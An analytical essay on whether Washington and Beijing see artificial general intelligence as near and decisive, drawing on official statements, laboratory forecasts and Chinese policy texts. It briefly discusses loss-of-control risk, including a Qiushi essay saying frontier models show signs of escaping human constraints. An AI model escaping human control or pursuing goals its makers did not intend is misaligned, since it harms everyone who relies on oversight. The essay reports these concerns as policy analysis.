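# When the United States and China disagree about how near and how decisive AGI is

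## What it means for two governments to disagree about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and many observers say that their governments see AGI differently. In their account, Washington believes AGI is close and could settle the contest between the two countries, while Beijing sees AGI as a distant possibility and mainly wants to use AI across the economy. Such a difference would matter because governments act on what they expect. A government that expects its rival to gain overwhelming power within three years has reasons to hurry, sabotage or bargain that it would not have if it expected only better industrial software.

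Whether the contrast is accurate depends partly on what the two governments could be disagreeing about, and the vocabulary is looser than it looks.

### The basic terms

Two officials with the same evidence and forecasts could name very different dates for AGI because they define it differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A model could match a typical person years before it matches the most competent. Most definitions still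 have some elements in common, according to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. These are at least human-level performance across a general range of tasks that matter, and some autonomy.

The term "AGI" is used so loosely that people disagree about whether it already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties.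 He was also told that many people now say "AGI" when they mean something far beyond human level.

Translation can also mislead, because the usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can mean "general-purpose AI" as well. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, readers could safely take it in that sense when Beijing used it in 2017. They no longer can, because the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions it separately from general-purpose large models.

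Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it intuitively as a system more cognitively capable than large organisations of people. The paper describes four ways AGI could lead to superintelligence: developers could scale up existing methods, they could find new ones, large groups of AI agents could become superintelligent together, or AI could improve itself.

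That last path, recursive self-improvement, means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which can then do better research. It explains why some people think a small lead could become a huge one. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader's models stay about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. But if better models speed up the research, the gap can grow. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader's models are twice as capable as the follower's eighteen months after the leader started. Four and a half months later, they are almost five times as capable, though the lead is still six months. Real capability can't be measured this neatly, and chip shortages or slow experiments could hold back the acceleration. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of those frictions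 as an open question.

If the gap grew wide enough, it might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have unmatched cyberweapons and drones but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have that fear and could decide the fate of its rivals, so only this kind of lead is decisive in the full sense.

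### Four questions on which governments can differ

Two governments can disagree about when AGI will arrive, how much a lead in it is worth, how dangerous it is, and what route will lead to it. People often confuse these questions, although the answer to one settles very little about the others.

An estimate of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Timelines have shortened quickly since, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

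The value of a lead depends largely on nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Those who think it could imagine AI that finds every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks neither would work, because no state could test a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from all networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. Rendall and colleagues report a reply from writers who compare humans guessing at the limits of a superintelligence to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That comparison is a reason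 for humility, but not a positive reason to expect a monopoly. Fearon also allows that AGI could bring massive economic and conventional military advantages, which a government might prize highly even if they were not decisive.

How dangerous AGI is and how valuable it is are separate questions. The fear most specific to advanced AI is loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Fearon worries more that small groups could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons. A government that fears losing control has a reason to slow its own laboratories, whereas one that fears terrorists may only want to keep others from getting the models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that even officials who see the danger might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

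Expectations also differ about the route to AGI. In the leading American laboratories, Qian writes, the dominant theory is that AI will automate coding and then research, and that this software loop will lead to AGI. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to require embodied AI, meaning machines such as robots and vehicles that sense and act in the physical world and learn from the results. *China’s Embodied AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, documents official Chinese support for this technology, both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. Robots take time to build and to gather experience, so a government that expects AGI to come through them will tend to expect it later, and it will worry less about a shortage of chips. People can also disagree about what counts as AGI. In one leading scheme, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews, physical abilities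 make a system more general but are not required for AGI. Someone who believes that real intelligence needs a body could deny that a disembodied system is AGI even if it met that scheme's requirements.

How soon a government expects AGI is a separate question from how much it values being first. Suppose a government expects AGI in 2028 but thinks other countries would catch up with any breakthrough within six months, either by training their own models on the new model's outputs, a method called distillation, or by stealing the code. It also trusts its submarines to survive an attack, whatever AI the attacker has. If it came second, it would expect to lose half a year of sales and influence. This government has good reason to prepare its economy for AGI, but little reason to take big risks to get there first.

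*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that some people who expect AGI soon apparently do not expect it to transform the world dramatically. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that he doubts crossing some threshold of superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. He does think that American laboratories and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain if both slowed down but each gains by pressing on. A government could also hold the reverse combination of views, that AGI will be decisive but is forty years away.

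Here, a believer is a state that thinks AGI is both near and decisive. A doubter thinks AGI is distant, not decisive, or both, so the term covers governments with little in common. A government that doubts only that AGI is near could change its mind after a single startling model. The same model might not persuade a government that doubts that a lead in AGI would be decisive, because it would need to see a lead turn into power over other states.

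### What each side thinks the other believes

If each government either believes or doubts that AGI is near and decisive, there are four cases. When both believe, each has reason to fear the other's lead and to spend heavily on the most capable models. When both doubt, they compete over products and exports, much as they do over cars, and neither expects a final winner. Most observers describe a third case, in which the United States believes and China doubts. The reverse gets far less attention, though American disappointment with AI could bring it about.

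Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, build a larger grid from three questions: whether progress will speed up towards superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is truly racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds. The grid describes how things may actually stand, but governments have to act on guesses about which world they are in, and two governments may guess differently.

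Each government has a first-order belief about AGI and a second-order belief about what the other government thinks of AGI. The second-order belief can be wrong even when the first-order belief is right. Each of these four beliefs can take two values, so there are sixteen combinations. Both governments read each other correctly in only four of them.

Some of the worst combinations involve no believer. Two doubters may each be convinced that the other is a believer. Neither wants a race, but each builds up in self-defence because the other seems bent on domination, and each takes the other's buildup as proof of that aim. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Rendall and colleagues see a risk of this kind today. They think China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence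 first, but may feel compelled to race if the idea that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

Misjudging a rival can also lead a government to use force. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared its rival was about to build one might take preventive action, using sabotage, coercion or force to stop the rival from becoming stronger.

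### Why "what China believes" is shorthand

States do not hold beliefs the way people do. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Her example is "Way to AGI", a community of Chinese hobbyists that claims eight million members. Its wiki has hundreds of documents, but only two articles deal with AGI as a concept, and much of the rest is about making money from AI products.

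Prominent figures in Chinese AI disagree about AGI. DeepSeek says AGI is its goal, whereas Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, holds that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than pursuing AGI. A leading Chinese scientist quoted in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* says most company talk of AGI is a way to raise funds and attract attention.

Americans are no more united about AGI. Three OpenAI executives gave three different answers in 2026 about how close the company was to AGI, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would all be over if the United States lost AI to China. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find the reasoning behind that claim very hard to accept.

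Whose beliefs about AGI matter depends on the decision. National leaders decide whether to sign a treaty or strike a data centre, so the views that matter most there are theirs and those of the officials who brief them. The money and computing power behind the largest American models come mostly from companies and investors, who may be thinking mainly about one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents the argument that the race to AGI, so far as one exists, is mainly among American companies. Some decisions hardly depend on beliefs about AGI. Qian observes that automating code and research is useful to a laboratory whatever its managers think about AGI, so a country could build much of the same technology even if few people there believed in AGI.

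### What could follow from a disagreement

A government that believes AGI is near and decisive may see an opportunity if it thinks its rival doubts this. If the rival is putting its effort elsewhere, an early push might secure a decisive lead before the rival recognizes the danger. This strategy assumes that the lead would last and that the push itself would not alert the rival.

A mild disagreement could escalate if each government arms itself in response to beliefs it wrongly attributes to the other. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders who falsely believe they are in an arms race, or misjudge how close the race is, could take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

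The same disagreement might also make restraint easier. A doubter gives up little by accepting limits on something it does not value, and a believer that fears losing control may welcome the extra time. But compliance would be hard to check. A doubter has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors over a danger it considers remote, and a believer would be relying on the other side's word for its survival.

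## What Washington says and does about AGI

The belief that AGI is near is strongest in the American companies trying to build it. Their leaders give dates for AGI, or at least for the steps before it. A congressional commission has asked for a national programme to build AGI first. White House officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have talked far more about beating China than about when AGI will come.

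### The laboratories

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, both expect AI to take over AI research, which could set off recursive self-improvement. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028, though he added that it might completely fail to meet these goals. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors. He also warned in the essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

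The companies are already giving AI more of this work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code is a loose measure of research, since engineers can ship more of it without having better ideas. Anthropic also wrote that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. By August, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate research.

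AI companies' forecasts deserve some suspicion because the companies gain when investors believe their products are about to change the world, but some of the people making these forecasts have little to gain. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said the fear was not a marketing stunt, and that executives express it in private but soften it for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

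People can be sincere about when they expect AGI and still be wrong. In December 2024, *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) listed Altman and Elon Musk among those who thought the first AGI could arrive in 2025. Whether they were wrong depends on the definition of AGI.

### The Commission and the Biden White House

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. It defined AGI more strictly than most, as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

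The Commission gave no specific plan for the investment, and the public case for the programme rested more on the advantage of being first than on any forecast. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that move first in periods of rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. That argument could also apply to earlier technologies, such as the steam engine. It supports investing early in a new technology, but it doesn't show that AGI is close or that a lead in it would last.

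*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) took the idea of a Manhattan Project further. It said that American laboratories believed they were about to develop superintelligence and "could be right", but warned that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated all of them. If so, a crash programme might also speed up China's work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They thought that China would try to stop the United States from building a permanent advantage, possibly with a cyberattack. The Manhattan Project was therefore a disputed model even among Americans who took superintelligence seriously.

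On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, to name the greatest threat to national security. Sullivan said that China or Russia would be easy answers but instead named the scale and speed of the changes AI would bring, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Days later he told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

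Biden's senior officials were blunter in private. The reporters wrote that these officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but that every move, including the export controls on advanced chips, was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI. This is good evidence of what the officials cared about most, but weaker evidence that they believed in AGI, because the column summarises background conversations and doesn't say what date, if any, they had in mind. Despite the fear of losing to China, Sullivan thought that Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI.

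### The Trump administration

The administration set out its strategy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance", as quoted in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The plan's introduction describes a race for global dominance in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan also treats slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck, and most of it would make sense even if AGI were forty years away.

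Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, comes closest to a believer's position. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar, explained the reasoning to Thompson. A superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient, which would be a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense.

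Other officials talk about a race without saying what winning would mean. Doug Burgum, the Interior Secretary, has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Trump has said that AI may be "bigger than the internet". The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) opens with both clips, and its host, Ryan Hass, observes that the administration often uses the race to explain its drive to produce more energy and to limit regulation of AI companies. Officials might want both policies anyway, so their talk of a race is weak evidence of what they expect from AGI.

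Since September 2026, American officials' use of the word "superintelligence" has been an even poorer guide to whether they believe in AGI. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported that Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence". A week later he signed an order telling federal agencies to make the change. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order gave regulators 60 days to define the term. The order binds only the agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*. An American official who speaks of "super intelligence" may therefore mean any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot. Anyone who counts such phrases as signs of belief in AGI will find a sudden increase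 that reflects only the change of name.

The same problem affects Trump's remark that superintelligence "may be too super", which gives *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) its title. The article appeared on 21 November, after Trump had met Xi and spoken of "joint guardrails", but the Russian state outlet RT had already reported in mid-October that Trump wanted to keep AI from becoming "too super" (*Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»*, 2026). Trump evidently accepts that AI could become too powerful, but the remark doesn't show whether he thinks this could happen soon.

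### Doubts about AGI

Some of Trump's advisers have denied that AGI is imminent. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and had now been proved wrong. David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, argued that the predicted rapid take-off, in which one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, had not occurred. He wrote that the leading models were instead bunching together. Like Krishnan, Sacks was disputing the date, but he was also disputing that whoever reached AGI first would keep their lead.

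After Trump approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China in December 2025, Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Brookings published a similar argument in reply, saying that his objection depended on superintelligence being imminent and that progress seemed to have reached a plateau. How much a chip sale matters does depend a great deal on how soon those chips could help to produce something decisive. But the plateau claim no longer holds. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the rate of improvement was rising, and Amodei dates a further sharp acceleration to that summer.

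An opinion piece in The Western Journal argues that the White House does not believe in superintelligence, citing the administration's 2026 publications and its treatment of Anthropic. Bessent's statements are hard to reconcile with this claim, unless he did not mean them.

Other critics worry more about what the pursuit of AGI crowds out than about whether AGI is near. CSIS collects several of their views. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu argue that AGI distracts American technology companies while China concentrates on uses available now. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at *Lawfare*, want the United States to move closer to China's approach. Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the country is pursuing the wrong goal. Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, so he apparently takes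 superintelligence seriously even though he thinks American companies give it too much attention.

These critics tend to assume that China is ahead in using AI, but the evidence is mixed. In a July 2024 survey cited by CSIS, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. The first figure counts organisations and the second counts people, so they could both be right. China's lead in factory robots is much clearer, with about two million in operation in 2024, five times the American number. Most of the argument for adopting AI would hold even if China were behind, because a country gains from using AI well whether or not AGI arrives.

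Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told Hass that the United States has a strong focus on AGI, "if not obsession". To explain it, he pointed to the laboratories, which are racing one another to reach AGI first. Sheehan sees the same focus in the wider American debate. He told Thompson that whenever an AI causes a safety incident or solves a famous mathematical problem, Americans immediately ask whether AGI is close.

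### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading laboratory, asked governments and companies to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. Musk and Altman agreed with his concerns. Altman said he would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027, and that the company had discussed pausing tests.

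Trump responded the next day that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. He said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A day later he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

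Trump's answer shows why it is hard to say what Washington believes. He places a very high value on winning and thinks the danger is overstated, but he gives no timeline. Someone who says "Whoever wins AI, wins" could expect a decisive superintelligence in 2028 or could just as easily think of AI as the next oil industry.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. He said the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate, and he preferred to let AI companies take the lead in making AI safer. Congress was divided and had done little. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident.

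In the most revealing reply, Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He also suspected them of worrying about lawsuits, since a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims. Sacks may only have been calling their bluff. But if he had thought that AGI was near and that a small lead would decide the contest with China, inviting the leading American companies to give up their lead would have been reckless.

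On 29 September, the day of the order on "super intelligence", the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. In November Bessent described a dialogue with China in which the two governments would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and would communicate about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down. Trump later rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

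### What researchers and the public expect

Researchers as a group have given later dates than the laboratory heads. The 2047 forecast from the 2023 expert survey was 13 years earlier than the one the same team obtained a year before. The respondents came from many countries, and their estimates are now three years old. Their forecast is still much later than Altman's 2028 target for an automated researcher, even allowing for the possibility that AI could automate research well before it could do everything else.

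Most Americans judge AI by the products they use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reports that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while many of its builders fear it could destroy humanity. The laboratories also worry that the public dislikes AI and hates data centres. State lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because residents object to the noise, the water use and the effect on their electricity bills. These complaints could slow an American race to AGI more than any official's doubts about it, even though they don't depend on a view about AGI.

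### Who acts on short timelines

The laboratories have changed what they do because they expect AI to build AI soon. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. It also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short and compares Anthropic to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The wait is indeed small next to the danger Amodei describes, but a company that expected recursive self-improvement in the 2040s would have no use for such a rule.

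Few federal measures seem to make sense only on a short timeline. More power stations and lighter regulation would suit a government that expected AGI in 2028, but they would also suit one that wanted a bigger software industry. The chip sales to China are easier to understand if AGI is distant or a lead in it is worth little. In October 2025, Axios (2025) compared private companies' effort to beat China to superintelligence with the Manhattan Project, a comparison the Commission had wanted to apply to a state programme. Axios also complained that the government was doing nothing to prepare Americans for the economic shock.

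The agreement with the companies and the dialogue on testing are partial exceptions, since both respond to dangers from the most advanced models, but neither commits the government to a date for AGI. RAND, a research institute that has long advised the US military, recommends that Washington spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how superintelligence will develop. Its plan, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), includes better information about frontier systems at home and abroad, tools for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. The government could take all of these measures without deciding whether to believe the laboratories' forecasts.

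For now, officials depend heavily on the AI labs to tell them how close AGI is. Sullivan warned in January 2025 that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, was developing outside government and security clearances. In September 2026 Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

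## What Beijing and the Chinese laboratories say about AGI

China's leaders have made only a few short public statements about AGI. Much of the argument about what they believe is over how to interpret one ambiguous term, 通用人工智能, in a handful of official documents. The founders of Chinese AI companies are far more open about wanting to build AGI, though they disagree about how.

### The official texts from 2017 to 2025

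In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A year later Xi Jinping said that AI would have a "profound impact" on the economy, society and international politics. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, reviewed this record in a staged debate in early 2025 on whether China was racing to build AGI. The sceptical side pointed out that the government's priorities after 2017 were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. These are all narrow applications that a government could want without thinking about a machine as capable as a person.

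In 2017 Beijing used the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either versatile software or human-level AI. Qian interprets it as versatile software.

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before. People were widely discussing human-level AI that spring, so someone probably raised the idea before the meeting.

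Party newspapers often explain what major announcements mean. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, an opinion article in the *People's Daily* referred to it and contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI. The article described the general kind as able to do several sorts of task and still in its "early stages". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then made 通用人工智能 a theme of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own programmes, mostly for uses such as health care, public services and urban management. All this suggests that officials took the Politburo to mean versatile AI. The newspaper's explanation isn't conclusive, though, because many people who expected human-level AI would also have called the systems of 2023 an early stage.

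In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". He called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. At about the same time Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the party's science commission, said China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* took this as an apparent rebuke to the American approach. It could also have been diplomatic reassurance, as one side in ChinaTalk's debate argued. Ding's remark is the better guide to policy because he is one of the country's most senior leaders, while Gao is a scientist. But Ding was talking about how China would compete, not when AGI might come.

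In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session on AI chaired by Xi. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. That July he told a major Chinese AI conference that a system should take a broad goal, break it into tasks, act, and use the results to refine its own behaviour. Qian considers the briefing the most direct sign that the leadership listens to scientists who care about AGI. The briefing is better evidence of access than of persuasion, because she doesn't report what Zheng told the Politburo about AGI or what its members made of it.

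The policy that followed, the "AI+" initiative, was about using AI. The government issued guidance for it in the summer of 2025, and officials want to bring AI into science, industry, culture, public services and government. Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar, told Thompson that this was China's biggest AI policy of recent years. When an earlier version appeared, ChinaTalk joked that AI+ meant AI plus "literally anything but AGI". But Qian reports that state-backed laboratories cite the initiative to justify research aimed at AGI, including work on AI agents and AI for science. Officials may not have had this research in mind when they wrote the policy.

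### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets out the government's priorities until 2030, has made the milder translation of 通用人工智能 harder to defend. In the plan, the government promises to encourage work on several kinds of AI, including agents and embodied AI, and to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能. In the next sentence it promises to promote 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", and models built for particular industries.

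These are the two separate items Qian points to. Chinese companies already had general-purpose models in March 2026, and the plan's aim is to develop and deploy them. Under the plan, the country must still find a path to 通用人工智能. If the term meant only versatile AI, the government would be asking researchers to find a way to build what companies were already selling.

The *People's Daily* had used the term in a similar way that January. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), the paper's commentator Peng Fei told the AI scientist Zeng Yi that people are full of enthusiasm when they discuss 通用人工智能, and contrasted this with how they discuss superintelligence. The contrast makes most sense if 通用人工智能 means the stage before superintelligence, as "AGI" does in English. This evidence comes from a single conversation on an opinion page, as did the 2023 explanation.

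Not everyone accepts the stronger translation, "artificial general intelligence". In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Stanford University's collection of expert comments on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society uses it, but Johanna Costigan, a writer and one of the forum's editors, writes "general-purpose AI". She argues that the Chinese term refers to the range of uses, not to human-like intelligence. Her translation leaves it unclear why the plan needs two terms.

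Costigan is more convincing about how much priority Beijing gives AGI. It appears in the Five-Year Plan but not in the 2026 Government Work Report, which covers a single year, and she infers that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal. Qian adds that the plan's executive summary also leaves out AGI. In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes that the government repeatedly calls on the country in the plan to "accelerate" its work on AI. The verb the plan uses for AGI, "explore," is modest by comparison.

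AI in general has become central to the plan. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of it, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also notes references to "fierce international competition" and to winning "the strategic initiative", and compares them with the language of America's AI Action Plan. Like American talk of a race, such language is weak evidence of a belief in AGI.

### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

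In the autumn of 2026, official Chinese writing about the dangers of AI became much more striking than anything Beijing had written about AGI. China published a new version of its AI safety framework in September. In an interview with Zhang Yong (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-head of AI Safety Connect, praised the framework for naming the risk of losing control of AI.

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The contributor, signing as Qing Yuan, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in ability that recursive self-improvement could bring about, the essay says AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.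 In 2025, The Economist had found the same journal describing AGI as a tool.

The translation of 智能爆发 in this passage is uncertain. Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", according to Jacques Thibodeau, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jacquesthibs. A burst could mean the current flood of new AI products. But Qing Yuan also writes that AI can iterate on itself and that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, which fits the stronger sense better. The passage includes a warning about human survival under either reading.

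Thibodeau reports that Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But it is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about deepfakes, cyberattacks, poor countries' lack of computing power and the slow pace of international rule-making, and it may reflect only the journal's view. Qing Yuan wants warning systems, firm red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also wants to leave industry room to experiment, and does not call for a slowdown. The essay recommends that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it is slow for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion within a year or two.

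The essay does not contain the term 通用人工智能, so an analyst who searched official texts for it would miss the most dramatic passage about where AI might lead. The essay also complicates the usual contrast between the two capitals. Two months earlier, Trump had dismissed similar warnings as exaggerated, so the party's journal was closer than the White House to Amodei's view of the danger of advanced AI.

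### What the laboratories want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." The Economist reported in 2025 that he thought it might be as little as two years away. At that time DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, provided all its funding, so Liang had less reason than most founders to say what investors like to hear. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed-door meeting with investors in May 2026 showed that Liang was still devoted to building AGI. Founders make large promises at such meetings, but Liang had already been stating this aim when DeepSeek took no outside money.

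Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. In a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. He carries on because he thinks other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. American researchers give much the same reason for racing.

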